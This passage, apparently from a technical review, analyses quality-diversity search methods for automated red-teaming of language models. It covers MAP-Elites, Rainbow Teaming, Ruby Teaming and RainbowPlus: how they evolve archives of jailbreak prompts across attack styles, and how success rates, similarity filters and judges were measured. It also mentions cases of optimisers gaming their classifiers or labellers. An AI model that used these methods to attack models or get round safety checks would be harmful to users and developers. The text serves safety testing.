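The same would probably happen with prompts, because mutation tends to lower their scores too, as it did in ToxSearch. Under this rule, a child scoring 0.44 would replace a parent scoring 0.50 47% of the time. The rule is meant to protect variety, but here it removes nearly all selection for higher scores, and the search finds no peak.

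Covantes Osuna and Sudholt also studied restricted tournament selection, in which a child competes with the most similar of *w* randomly chosen members. If *w* is too small, the sample often contains no close relative, so the child replaces a string from the other hill, and one hill takes over as before. Their proof of success requires *w* to be at least 2.5µ ln *n*. With ten strings of 30 bits, that means about 85 draws from a population of ten, so the child is compared with practically every member. For a red-teaming program, checking a new prompt against only a small sample of the archive may therefore save too little compute to justify the risk of missing close relatives, especially as comparing two embeddings takes much less compute than querying the target.

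*On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021) presents proofs and experiments in which breeding mainly from low-ranked members beats choosing parents at random, on problems where a population is essential. Breeding from low-ranked members, the opposite of usual practice, gives a lagging group more chances to catch up before a stronger one replaces it.

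### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing does reward difference. It treats fitness as a resource that similar candidates have to divide among themselves. Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the Benefits and Risks of Using Fitness Sharing for Multimodal Optimisation*, define it as follows, in its standard form:

shared fitness of x = f(x) ÷ Σ sh(x, y)

sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − d(x, y) ÷ σ)

The sum runs over the whole population, including x itself, and σ is the distance at which sharing stops. For example, three identical prompts that each score 0.9 have a shared fitness of 0.3 each, while an unrelated prompt that scores 0.5 keeps its 0.5. If the search drops one copy, the other two rise to 0.45, which is still below the unrelated prompt. The last copy returns to 0.9 only if the search drops a second one.

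The 2009 paper applied sharing to whole populations. At each step, the search adds a new child to the population, then removes whichever individual leaves the set with the highest total shared fitness. The strings with the most and the fewest ones are the furthest from the others, so they always survive, and they can only move outwards towards the two peaks. The method becomes impractical when the search produces many children at once, because 20 parents and 20 children give about 138 billion possible sets of 20 to compare.

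The usual version ranks individuals by their shared fitness, which takes much less computation. With only two strings it fails more than half the time, but with three or more it succeeds, sometimes after all the strings have climbed the same hill. When that happens, crowding near the peak eventually lowers their shared fitness so much that strings further down the slope rank higher. The lowest string then moves back down and climbs the other hill.

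Large batches of children can undo this. Suppose a population of two 30-bit strings, both copies of the same peak, produces six children. Four are also copies of the peak, and two differ from it by one bit. The six copies each have a shared fitness of 3.814 and the two near misses each have 3.816, so the search keeps the near misses and loses the peak. In experiments by Oliveto and colleagues, sharing worked when each step produced fewer than half as many children as there were parents, and almost always failed when it produced at least as many. A red-teaming program that wrote dozens of variants of its best attack in one batch could lose that attack this way, unless it stored the attack separately.

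The proofs also use a distance based on the number of ones in each string, which is the feature that distinguishes the two hills. Oliveto and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments that counted differing bits instead, a measure that requires no knowledge of the problem. For prompts, no one knows in advance which feature separates one weakness of the target from another.

### Novelty search and local competition

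Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and dropped the objective altogether. Their novelty search, which they set out at length in 2011, selects candidates only for being unlike earlier ones:

novelty(x) = (1 ÷ k) × Σ d(x, y_i), for i = 1 to k

Here y_1 to y_k are the *k* behaviours closest to x among those in the archive and the current population. A behaviour describes what a candidate does rather than how it is written. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, it was a simulated robot's final position. In red teaming, it could be the target's reply, or a description of the attack's topic and method. At each generation, the search scores the candidates for novelty, breeds from the most novel and adds some of them to the archive. Without the archive, the search could keep alternating between two kinds of behaviour, because each would look new again after a short absence.

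The formula uses the nearest neighbours because an average over the whole archive can hide repetition. Suppose an archive holds 100 attacks, and a new one lies at distance 0.1 from five of them and at distance 1 from the other 95. Its average distance from all 100 is 0.955, which makes it look highly original even though the archive already holds five similar attacks. Its average distance from its five nearest neighbours is only 0.1, which reflects that similarity.

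Novelty search rewards behaviour that differs from what has already been tried, instead of progress toward a goal, and it can reach goals that a direct search misses. If robots in a maze are scored on how close they get to the exit, the search tends to keep those that run into a dead end next to the exit and discard those that set off on the longer route. Novelty search soon runs out of new behaviour to reward in the dead end, so it begins to favour robots that go elsewhere.

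A robot that keeps looking for new places in a maze has a good chance of reaching the exit, because the number of places is limited. But there is no such limit on prompts, so a program rewarded only for novelty could keep writing original prompts indefinitely that the target answers harmlessly. A red-teaming search therefore also needs to favour prompts that succeed.

Lehman and Stanley addressed this with local competition in another 2011 paper, on simulated creatures. Each candidate gets a second score, the number of its *k* nearest neighbours that it outperforms, and the search selects for both novelty and this local score. For example, an attack scoring 0.5 whose three nearest neighbours score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 beats all three, while an attack scoring 0.8 among neighbours at 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9 beats only one. An ordinary search would select the 0.8 attack, but local competition favours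 the 0.5 attack because it is the best of its kind so far. This lets a weak new approach survive while the search improves it.

### MAP-Elites

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune reached a similar result with less machinery. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), they present MAP-Elites as easier to implement and understand than novelty search with local competition. Once the tester has chosen the features that define the cells, the algorithm works as follows:

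1. Generate some random candidates, and find the fitness and features of each.
2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep only the fittest.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of the candidate in it.
4. Find the fitness and features of the copy.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, put the copy there. If the cell is occupied, replace the occupant only if the copy is fitter.
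6. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out, then return the whole grid.

The candidate in each cell is called its elite. Mutation can change a candidate's features, so a mutated copy often belongs in a different cell from its parent, and a good idea in one cell can produce the first candidate in another. Deterministic crowding does not allow this spread, because a child can only replace its parent. Rainbow Teaming runs the same loop on attack prompts, while ToxSearch-S replaces the fixed grid with groups of similar prompts that form during the search.

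The analysis of TwoMax offers some support for the grid. Sudholt discusses a related method called clearing, which sets the fitness of every candidate to zero except the best in each neighbourhood. If each possible number of ones counts as a neighbourhood, and the population is large enough to fill them all, the search finds both peaks about as fast as with crowding or sharing. For strings of 30 bits, this amounts to a grid with 31 cells. The method works because neighbouring cells are one small mutation apart, which may not be true of attack styles.

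Mouret and Clune want users to see what is possible across the whole range of features, and what they would give up by choosing one kind of solution over another. They add that the collection can supply a new starting point when an earlier solution stops working. A red-teamer is in this position when a developer blocks their best attack. They describe their experimental data as preliminary and ask readers not to draw firm conclusions about performance.

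The grid divides the evaluation budget, as well as the candidates, among its cells. A search with 1,000 queries and 100 filled cells averages ten queries per cell, and most of those queries go to cells whose elites are weaker than the best one in the grid.

### Twelve wordings of three ideas

An invented example shows how much the budget matters. A program has three ideas for an attack, A, B and C, and four wordings of each. The judge would give them the following scores, and the program tries the wordings of each idea from left to right:

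| Idea | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose a program has six trials and is barred only from exact repeats. If it works through A first, it tries all four wordings of A and two of B, so it covers two ideas and its best score is 0.9. That score is partly luck, since the best would have been 0.6 if it had started with B and 0.8 if it had started with C.

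A program that rejects everything similar to an earlier attempt can test only one wording of each idea. It covers all three ideas, but its best score is 0.3. It also leaves half its budget unused, because after three attempts it has no acceptable wording left.

A program that keeps one elite per idea and gives each idea two trials also covers all three ideas. Its elites score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If a judge score of 0.7 or more counts as a successful attack, this program has found none after six trials. The program that started with A has found two, both from the same idea.

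After all twelve trials, the elites score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The program now has the best attack on the list and a second successful attack based on a different idea. The ban on exact repeats would also have found both, because twelve trials are enough to test every wording on the list. In a real search, no budget covers every wording, and what the program writes next depends on what it has kept. The first three wordings of C score no more than 0.2, so a search that kept only its highest scorers would probably have dropped C before reaching the wording that scores 0.8. The grid keeps the best wording of C found so far, however low it scores.

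## Rainbow Teaming: one best attack for each type

Running MAP-Elites on attack prompts requires a set of cells, a way to mutate a prompt, and a way to decide which of two prompts is better. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) defined the cells by hand and used language models to mutate and compare prompts. They describe their work as the first to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models.

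Rainbow Teaming stores the best attack of each type in a grid. The main grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, making 100 cells that each hold at most one prompt. There are two reasons for this design. An attack that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another, so a stored attack can be a stepping stone to a distant cell. Developers also need varied attacks to diagnose and train models.

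### One iteration

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a chatbot's rules forbid jokes about certain professions. The rows of the grid are professions and the columns are attack styles. One iteration might then run as follows:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random. This one is in the cell for lawyers and role play, and asks the chatbot to act as a comedian who jokes about lawyers.
2. Pick a destination cell, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. Here it is the cell for judges and misspellings.
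3. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt in two stages. The first changes the subject from lawyers to judges, and the second adds the misspellings.
4. Discard the child if its wording is too close to its parent's.
5. Send the child to the target model.
6. Have the judge compare the target's reply with its stored reply to the prompt now in the destination cell. If the child drew the more harmful reply, it takes over the cell. If the cell was empty, the child simply moves in.

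A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did both the rewriting and the judging.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, this loop chooses the child's cell before the mutation. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this order because a classifier could sort children into the wrong cells, and a mutator without a target cell might miss whole categories. But nothing in the loop checks whether the child fits its cell. The judge evaluates only the replies, so a prompt could end up in the misspellings column even if the mutator failed to add any misspellings.

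### The bias towards weak cells

Choosing the destination first also lets the search direct its effort. The fitness F of a cell is the probability, according to Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, that the reply to its prompt is unsafe. The search picks a destination z with this probability:

p(z) ∝ exp(−F(z) ÷ t), with t = 0.1

The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, but the comment beside it describes a bias towards low fitness, which requires one. At t = 0.1 the bias is strong. If 99 cells have a fitness of 0.9 and one has 0.2, that one receives about 92% of the attempts, compared with 1% if every cell were equally likely to be picked. Small differences in fitness have much less effect. A cell at 0.8 is only 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one at 0.9.

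Favoring weak cells uses fewer queries on cells that already hold good attacks than sampling the grid evenly would. But if the target never fails in some cell, that cell stays weak and keeps getting most of the attempts.

Samvelyan and colleagues did not test the search with only this bias removed. The closest comparison is a version that mutates each prompt within its own cell. Because the search picks parents evenly, this version should also spread the mutated prompts evenly across cells. It found fewer successful attacks than the full method, but it also no longer adapted prompts from one cell for use in another, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bias.

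### The similarity filter

A prompt can move to a new cell without changing much, because the categories overlap. A joke request set in a Victorian courtroom fits both the role play and historical scenario categories, so a search could fill several cells with nearly the same effective prompt.

The similarity filter in step 4 is meant to prevent this. It uses BLEU to measure how much wording a child shares with its parent, and discards the child if the score is 0.6 or higher. The filter removes about 24% of children, each of which has used calls to the mutator but no query to the target.

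Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times with the filter and three times without it:

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (share of the archive, judged by GPT-4) | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

A higher value means more repetition on every measure except the success rate. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. BERTScore compares the embeddings of their words. The compression ratio is how much a standard program can shrink the archive by exploiting repeated text. Without the filter, the archive compresses to less than a sixth of its size.

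The grid alone evidently did not keep the attacks varied. Both versions used the same 100 cells, but one archive was much more repetitive than the other, and coverage would not have shown this difference.

The filter lowered the attack success rate by seven percentage points, or about seven prompts in an archive of 100. This is a fairly direct measurement of how much enforcing novelty reduced success in one search, but some of the gap may come from testing fewer prompts. If both versions ran for the same number of iterations, the filtered one tested about a quarter fewer. The 92 successes in the filtered archive probably still include more distinct attacks than the 99 in the unfiltered one, because those 99 share so much wording.

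The filter compares each child only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can both pass even if they are near-copies of each other. A close paraphrase of the parent can also pass.

### Why the judge compares two replies

The first version of Rainbow Teaming used a classifier instead of a pairwise judge. The classifier scored each reply, and the search kept the prompt with the higher score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of AI systems that met their objectives in unintended ways, includes Samvelyan's account of this version. The search produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to mark safe replies as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work.

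In a later experiment, the search kept whichever prompt had the higher Llama Guard score instead of using a judge to compare replies. Its success rate went up according to Llama Guard but down according to GPT-4, which had no part in the search. The archive also almost stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum of 1, because no new prompt could score higher. A judge that compares two replies can still choose one when both are clearly unsafe.

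The comparison takes more computation. The judge compares each pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour one position. The search then takes a majority vote over several judgements. In most experiments this meant four calls to the judge for each call to the target.

Llama Guard still influences which cell is chosen as the destination. If the classifier wrongly rates a cell's prompt as a strong attack, that cell will receive few further attempts.

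### Results on the models of 2024

The figures below date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all the target models. The figures are useful for judging the search method but not for estimating how often current models fail.

The four main targets were small open models: Llama 2-chat 7B, Llama 3-Instruct 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations. Samvelyan and colleagues list a batch size of 32 prompts per iteration for these experiments. At that size, each search would have generated 64,000 new prompts, of which about 49,000 would have passed the filter and reached the target. However, their cost estimate gives a batch size of 16 for most experiments, which would halve both numbers.

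With GPT-4 as the judge, about 92% of the prompts in the final archives succeeded against the two Llama models and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna. Results were similar with Llama Guard as the judge. The rate was also at least 90% against the larger versions of Llama 2. These rates cover only the 100 prompts in each final archive and exclude the tens of thousands of candidate prompts that lost their comparisons.

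On a sample of 100 replies, the two automatic judges agreed with human annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (81% for GPT-4 and 78% for Llama Guard, compared with 83%). The annotators were four of the paper's authors. In a separate test on cybersecurity prompts, the automatic judge counted every prompt in the archives as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94% as successes.

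Using stored attacks as parents gave a higher success rate on the safety grid than writing every prompt from scratch. Samvelyan and colleagues give exact figures for a harmless variant of the task, a search for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B would get wrong. The full method filled 97% of the cells with a mean fitness of 0.91, while the version without stored parents filled 90% with a mean fitness of 0.79. The questions from the version without stored parents were also more repetitive, with a self-BLEU of 0.60 against 0.50. Keeping a varied archive made this search more effective, although the filter added to it lowered the success rate somewhat in the safety test.

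The success rate was far lower on JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful requests, where the search had to obtain specific harmful replies. Samvelyan and colleagues generated ten prompts for each request and counted a prompt as successful if any of four replies was harmful. The benchmark's classifier marked 8 of the 1,000 prompts as successful, covering 7 requests. Llama Guard marked 66, covering 41. On the main grid, the search can fill a cell with whichever request in that category the target is most likely to answer, which probably explains much of the difference from 92%.

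The same test included PAIR, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for one given request. PAIR generated 2,000 prompts using the same mutator as Rainbow Teaming. The benchmark's classifier counted one of them as successful, and Llama Guard counted 14. PAIR's prompts were also more repetitive, with a self-BLEU of 0.74 against 0.51 for Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming did better on both success and variety, but the programs differ in many ways, including the hand-written examples that Rainbow Teaming gives its mutator for each attack style, so the result does not show that variety caused the success.

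Samvelyan and colleagues also tried each finished archive on other models. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded in at least one of four tries, according to Llama Guard:

| Archive built against | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
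| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, an archive was about half as successful against a new model as against its original target. Archives built against the more resistant Llama models transferred better. The Mistral archive covered the same 100 cells as the others, but only 1% of its prompts worked on Llama 2. A full grid is therefore specific to the model it was built against, so developers would need to run a new search for each model they want to test.

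Other researchers may not get the same success rates. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld their code and mutation instructions because of the risk of misuse. *Ruby Teaming*, a later paper that redesigns the cell, reports a success rate of only 54% for its own run of Rainbow Teaming.

### Training a model on the archive

To test whether the attacks could improve a model, Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives, with 1,500 prompts in total, against Llama 2-chat 7B. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to the prompts in 12 of the archives, and the researchers trained the 7B model on those refusals. They kept the other three archives for testing.

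The success rate on the 300 test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3% according to GPT-4. But these prompts probably resembled the training prompts closely, because the same search had generated both sets from the same grid against the same model. A new search against the trained model was a harder test, and its success rate reached 39% after 2,000 iterations. Training had more than halved the success rate of a new search, but testing only on the stored prompts would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

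The model also became somewhat more resistant to PAIR, a different attack program. PAIR's success rate on the JailbreakBench requests, as judged by Llama Guard, dropped from 14% to zero. The model's scores on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the variety of the attacks, because Samvelyan and colleagues did not report a comparison with a model trained on an equally large but more repetitive set, such as archives built without the similarity filter. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) writes that the method has helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models, but he gives no figures for that use in the impact statement.

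### Categories chosen by people

The grid enforces variety only along the axes its designers chose. The search never targets an attack style that nobody listed, because the grid has no column for it. If the mutator happens to produce such an attack, the archive stores it under another style.

Some of the listed styles are also similar to each other. Slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects all change the surface wording. Role play, hypotheticals and historical scenarios all place the request in an imagined setting, and Tava's study of attacker collapse counted requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals as a single family. An attacker that had collapsed onto that family could still fill about 30 of the 100 cells, so a count of filled cells would include the same weakness many times.

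The labels can be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a related failure in ACES, a program that fills a MAP-Elites archive with programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments claiming that simple code required advanced skills. The second model copied those claims into its labels, and mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

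Rainbow Teaming labels each attack according to the instruction given to the mutator. This leaves no labelling model to mislead, but an attack may not match its label. The reported tests partly check the risk category, because Llama Guard counts an attack as successful only if the reply violates the attack's assigned category. They include no similar check of the attack style.

Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that later systems might discover categories automatically. They defend the present design by arguing that developers need a thorough diagnosis of a model's weaknesses, which a labelled grid presents in a readable form. If attacks succeed in most cells of the fraud row but fail in most cells of the self-harm row, a developer can see at once that the model's refusals of fraud requests need work. Automatically discovered clusters have no names,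 so someone must read the prompts to learn what they contain. A fixed grid also lets developers compare the same cells before and after training.

This reply is stronger for the risk categories than for the attack styles. Developers already have to list the harms a model must refuse, and the tester wants to cover every item. There is no such authoritative list of attack styles, and red-teamers hope to find new ones. Hand-made grids are still used, however. For example, *T-MAP* (2026), which searches for attacks on AI agents, has an archive of eight risk categories by eight attack styles.

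### One prompt per cell

The other main limit is the size of the archive. Five unrelated role-play attacks about fraud might work on a model, but the archive keeps only one. A new prompt can replace one that also worked and used a completely different idea. The archive can therefore show that a type of attack succeeds, but not how many separate weaknesses it exploits.

This matters more for training than for diagnosis. A developer needs only one working example to know that the model is vulnerable in a cell, but training on that example may leave the model vulnerable to the other four. The new search's 39% success rate against the trained model is consistent with this, although Samvelyan and colleagues did not examine whether the new attacks used ideas that the earlier archives had discarded.

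"Rainbow Teaming" points out that a tester can get more prompts by adding categories or storing several prompts in each cell. Saved copies of the archive from earlier in the run can also supply prompts that the search later replaced, which might increase the number available tenfold. However, more categories would spread the budget over more cells, and the replaced prompts are not necessarily different from the ones that replaced them. Later systems instead changed what each cell stores.

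### A small test on commercial models

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, tried a simpler version of the idea on three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and on Devstral-small-2, an open coding model that Mitra describes as having no dedicated safety training. The search evolves combinations of ready-made parts, such as a framing and a text encoding, and assembles each prompt from templates. Its grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length.

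In this small experiment, a population of 30 prompts evolved for 30 generations, giving about 900 prompts per commercial model. Each contained the same unspecific request for help with something harmful. The judge checked replies for typical refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and up to 1 for compliance. After checking 50 replies by hand, Mitra estimated that the judge was wrong about 12% of the time.

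The best attack score was 0.8 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, 0.4 against Claude and 1 against the open model. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini scored highest with hypothetical and multi-turn framings, and attacks on Gemini with direct and multi-turn ones. Every strategy scored exactly 0.4 against Claude, so the search had no better prompts to select. Mitra suggests that a larger budget might have changed this and does not claim that Claude resists all such attacks.

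The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%. A prompt can occupy an empty cell even if the target refuses it, so this figure counts the types that the search tried, whether or not they worked. Coverage stopped growing around generation 20.

Mitra argues that a map of strategies and encodings is more useful to a defender than a single safety score. The differences between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini illustrate the point, but they are weak evidence about the models themselves because Mitra used one vague request and an error-prone judge, and reported no repeat runs. A reply without a refusal phrase may not contain anything harmful, especially when the request names no particular harm. Mitra also didn't compare the results with a search that had no grid, so the experiment cannot show whether keeping one attack per cell raised or lowered the success rate.

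## Ruby Teaming, RainbowPlus and EvoFlint: changing what each cell stores

Three systems that came after Rainbow Teaming keep a grid but change what each cell stores. Ruby Teaming (2024) gives each cell a short memory of earlier winners, and RainbowPlus (2025) stores every prompt that scores above a threshold. EvoFlint (2026) stores plans for whole conversations and is the only one of the three that checks how closely a new attack resembles those already in its cell.

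### A memory of recent winners

Ruby Teaming's grid has 11 risk categories and ten attack styles, for a total of 110 cells. The search follows Rainbow Teaming's loop but uses the memory only in the second stage of mutation, which changes the attack style. In that stage, the mutator also receives the last three prompts that won the destination cell, each with a short critique. When a prompt wins, a separate model writes its critique, commenting on how harmful the target's reply was for that risk category. The new prompt and its critique then replace the oldest pair in the memory.

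In the earlier example of a chatbot that must not joke about certain professions, the destination might be the cell for judges and misspellings. The mutator might see three misspelled requests for jokes about judges, along with a comment that one reply joked about courtrooms and barely mentioned judges. It would use this information to write the new prompt.

Unlike a tabu list, this memory holds only winning prompts, so the search can repeat failed attempts. The mutator is told to use the critiques to write a more harmful prompt, but it isn't told to write a different one. Showing it recent winners may even make new prompts more similar to them. The similarity filter would not prevent this, because it never compares a new prompt with those in memory.

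*Ruby Teaming* reports a clear gain in attack success over Rainbow Teaming. The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model acted as mutator, judge and critic. After the run, Llama Guard 2 classified 74% of the archive's prompts (81 of 110) as successful, against 54% (59 of 110) for the researchers' own run of Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming stopped improving at about 2,000 iterations, roughly when Ruby Teaming peaked.

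Two risk categories account for 13 of the 22 extra successes. In specialised advice (unqualified medical, legal or financial advice), successful cells rose from zero to seven out of ten, and in privacy they rose from three to nine. Five of the 11 categories did not change.

The paper also reports gains in diversity of 6% on Shannon's evenness index and 3% on Simpson's diversity index:

evenness = H ÷ ln(number of categories)

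Simpson's diversity = 1 − D

H and D are the Shannon and Simpson indices described earlier, and the categories here are the 11 types of risk. Evenness rose from 0.89 to 0.95 and Simpson's diversity from 0.87 to 0.90, so the gains are in percentage points. The effective number of categories, exp(H), rose from 8.5 to 9.8, which is a real improvement in breadth. But both indices depend only on how many prompts succeeded in each risk category, so they don't measure whether the attacks within a category differ. If all nine successful privacy prompts were rewordings of one attack, neither index would change.

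### More memory did not help

The researchers tried three memory sizes for 1,000 iterations each. The success rate was 62% with two remembered prompts per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. The difference between two and three is only about three prompts in an archive of 110, and the paper reports no repeat runs, so that difference could be luck. The drop from three to four is larger, about 18 prompts. A small mutator may handle a longer list of examples badly, but the paper doesn't explain the drop and concludes only that a larger memory does not necessarily help.

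A weak mutator may also explain part of the main result. Samvelyan and colleagues reported about 92% success for Rainbow Teaming against the same target. *Ruby Teaming* reports that its experiments did not precisely reproduce those results, and attributes this mainly to its mutator, which was a tenth the size of the original. Adding the memory closed about half of the gap in success rate. It is unclear whether the memory would help a mutator that already succeeds about nine times in ten.

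In a further test, the researchers asked GPT-4 for five variants of each of the 81 successful prompts, keeping the risk category and attack style similar. Of the 271 new prompts they obtained, 61% worked. With little effort, this added about 165 working prompts, most of them presumably similar to the originals. The number of working prompts is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses a search has found, which matters a great deal for RainbowPlus.

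### Keeping everything that works

Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, removed the limit on cell size. Their grid again has ten risk categories and ten attack styles, and each iteration runs as follows:

1. Pick a parent at random from all the stored prompts.
2. Pick a destination cell at random, with every cell equally likely.
3. Have the mutator write 20 new versions of the parent for that cell.
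4. Filter out versions whose wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the rest to the target, and have a small version of Llama Guard give each reply a probability of being unsafe.
6. Add to the cell every prompt whose reply scores above 0.6.

The search never removes a prompt, so a cell can grow for as long as the search runs.

Scoring each prompt separately makes this affordable. Suppose Rainbow Teaming kept several prompts per cell and admitted a new one only if it beat every prompt already there. The second prompt in a cell would need one comparison, the third would need two, and so on. To add M prompts to each of N cells, the judge would have to make this many decisions:

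pairwise comparison: N × (1 + 2 + … + M) = N × M × (M + 1) ÷ 2

separate scores: N × M

Making 20 additions to each of 100 cells takes 21,000 comparisons, versus 2,000 scores. Dang and colleagues describe this as a change from order M²N to order MN, so the work of filling a cell grows in proportion to its size instead of the square of its size.

The proof compares RainbowPlus with a hypothetical multi-prompt version of Rainbow Teaming and assumes that every new prompt qualifies. The original Rainbow Teaming compares each child with only one stored prompt, so it never needed M² comparisons. The proof also shows a reduction only in judge calls, because both versions would query the target once per new prompt. In practice, RainbowPlus took less time than the researchers' own run of Rainbow Teaming against two of four target models (for example, 10.8 hours versus 14.8 for Llama 3.1 8B) and more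 time against the other two, but it tested many more prompts in that time.

Separate scores also bring back a problem that Samvelyan and colleagues found with Llama Guard, whose scores rose while success according to another judge fell. Dang and colleagues used a larger Llama Guard model for the final evaluation than for the search, but models from the same family may share errors, and the researchers did not use a judge from another family.

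### What "unique" means

Against Ministral-8B, an open model from Mistral, RainbowPlus stored an average of 10,418 prompts. Dang and colleagues describe this as about 100 times as many unique prompts as Rainbow Teaming's 100, but they do not define "unique". The archive stores prompts as sets, which would remove exact duplicates at most.

Near-duplicates can easily enter a cell. The description of the method mentions a step that selects a varied subset of the new prompts, but the pseudocode compares them only with their parent. It does not compare them with the prompts already in the cell or with one another, even though the same mutator wrote all 20 from the same prompt for the same cell. Read literally, the pseudocode even accepts the whole batch if any one prompt differs enough from the parent, though that may just be loose notation.

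The figure of 100 for Rainbow Teaming is the number of cells, so that search could not have ended with more, however many working attacks it found. It also generated only one new prompt per iteration, or about 1,000 in all, while RainbowPlus could generate up to 20,000. RainbowPlus therefore kept roughly half of its prompts, and the ratio of 100 to one mostly reflects the different storage rules and numbers of prompts.

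An experiment on batch size supports this reading. Dang and colleagues ran RainbowPlus against Llama 2 7B for 50 iterations with different numbers of mutations per iteration, three times each:

| Mutations per iteration | Prompts written | Prompts stored | Success rate of the stored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 80% |
| 5 | 250 | 67 | 82% |
| 10 | 500 | 120 | 91% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 277 | 90% |
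| 30 | 1,500 | 429 | 87% |

At every setting, the search stored 24% to 29% of the prompts it generated. If it had rejected near-duplicates, that share would probably have fallen as the batches grew, because the thirtieth rewording of a prompt is more likely than the fifth to resemble an earlier one.

Dang and colleagues measured variety as 1 minus self-BLEU on single words. RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming both scored 0.84 against Ministral, which they take to mean that RainbowPlus kept its variety while producing far more prompts. But they calculated the score for a version of RainbowPlus with one prompt per cell, because self-BLEU takes too much computation on thousands of prompts. Those 100 prompts come from 100 different combinations of risk and style. They did not measure the other 10,300 or so, although they could have scored random samples of 100 from the full archive. They also plotted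 the prompts on a two-dimensional map, where RainbowPlus covers a wider area than Rainbow Teaming, but 10,000 points normally cover more area than 100 even if both sets come from the same source.

### Why the success rates differ

The abstract reports that RainbowPlus reached a success rate of up to 95.55% against Ministral, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. The 95.55% and the 10,418 prompts come from different archives. The 95.55% counts only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell at the end of the run, while the full archive had a success rate of 87.39% on the same starting prompts. Both rates are far above Rainbow Teaming's, and RainbowPlus also had a higher success rate on every other combination of target and starting prompts that Dang and colleagues tried.

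It is hard to say how much of this comes from storing more prompts per cell, because other things differed too. RainbowPlus tested up to 20 times as many prompts, and its best version picked the top prompt from about 100 in each cell. Shelar and Desell later compared RainbowPlus with ToxSearch-S on an equal budget, but this earlier test did not use equal budgets.

How each archive admits prompts also affects the success rate. RainbowPlus stores only prompts that its judge scored above 0.6, so a type of attack that never works leaves an empty cell, which is left out of the success rate. In Rainbow Teaming, such a cell keeps its weak prompt and counts as a failure. Even with one mutation per iteration, RainbowPlus's stored prompts had a success rate of 80%, though there were only 14.

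Dang and colleagues used the target model as Rainbow Teaming's judge to save memory on their single graphics card. A safety-trained chat model may compare harmful replies badly or avoid choosing between them. Against Google's Gemma 2 9B, Rainbow Teaming's success rate was between 3% and 14% depending on the starting prompts, while the best version of RainbowPlus reached 66% to 91%. A judge that rarely preferred the new reply could explain Rainbow Teaming's low rate, because most of the starting prompts would stay in place.

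The threshold, by contrast, affected both the success rate and the size of the archive. In another short experiment on Llama 2, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 66% to 94% but cut the archive from 210 prompts to 102. The stricter threshold therefore made the archive look more effective even though it held fewer working prompts, about 96 compared with 139. Dang and colleagues did not run the method without the multi-prompt archive or without the similarity filter, so their experiments do not measure how much requiring novelty reduced attack success.

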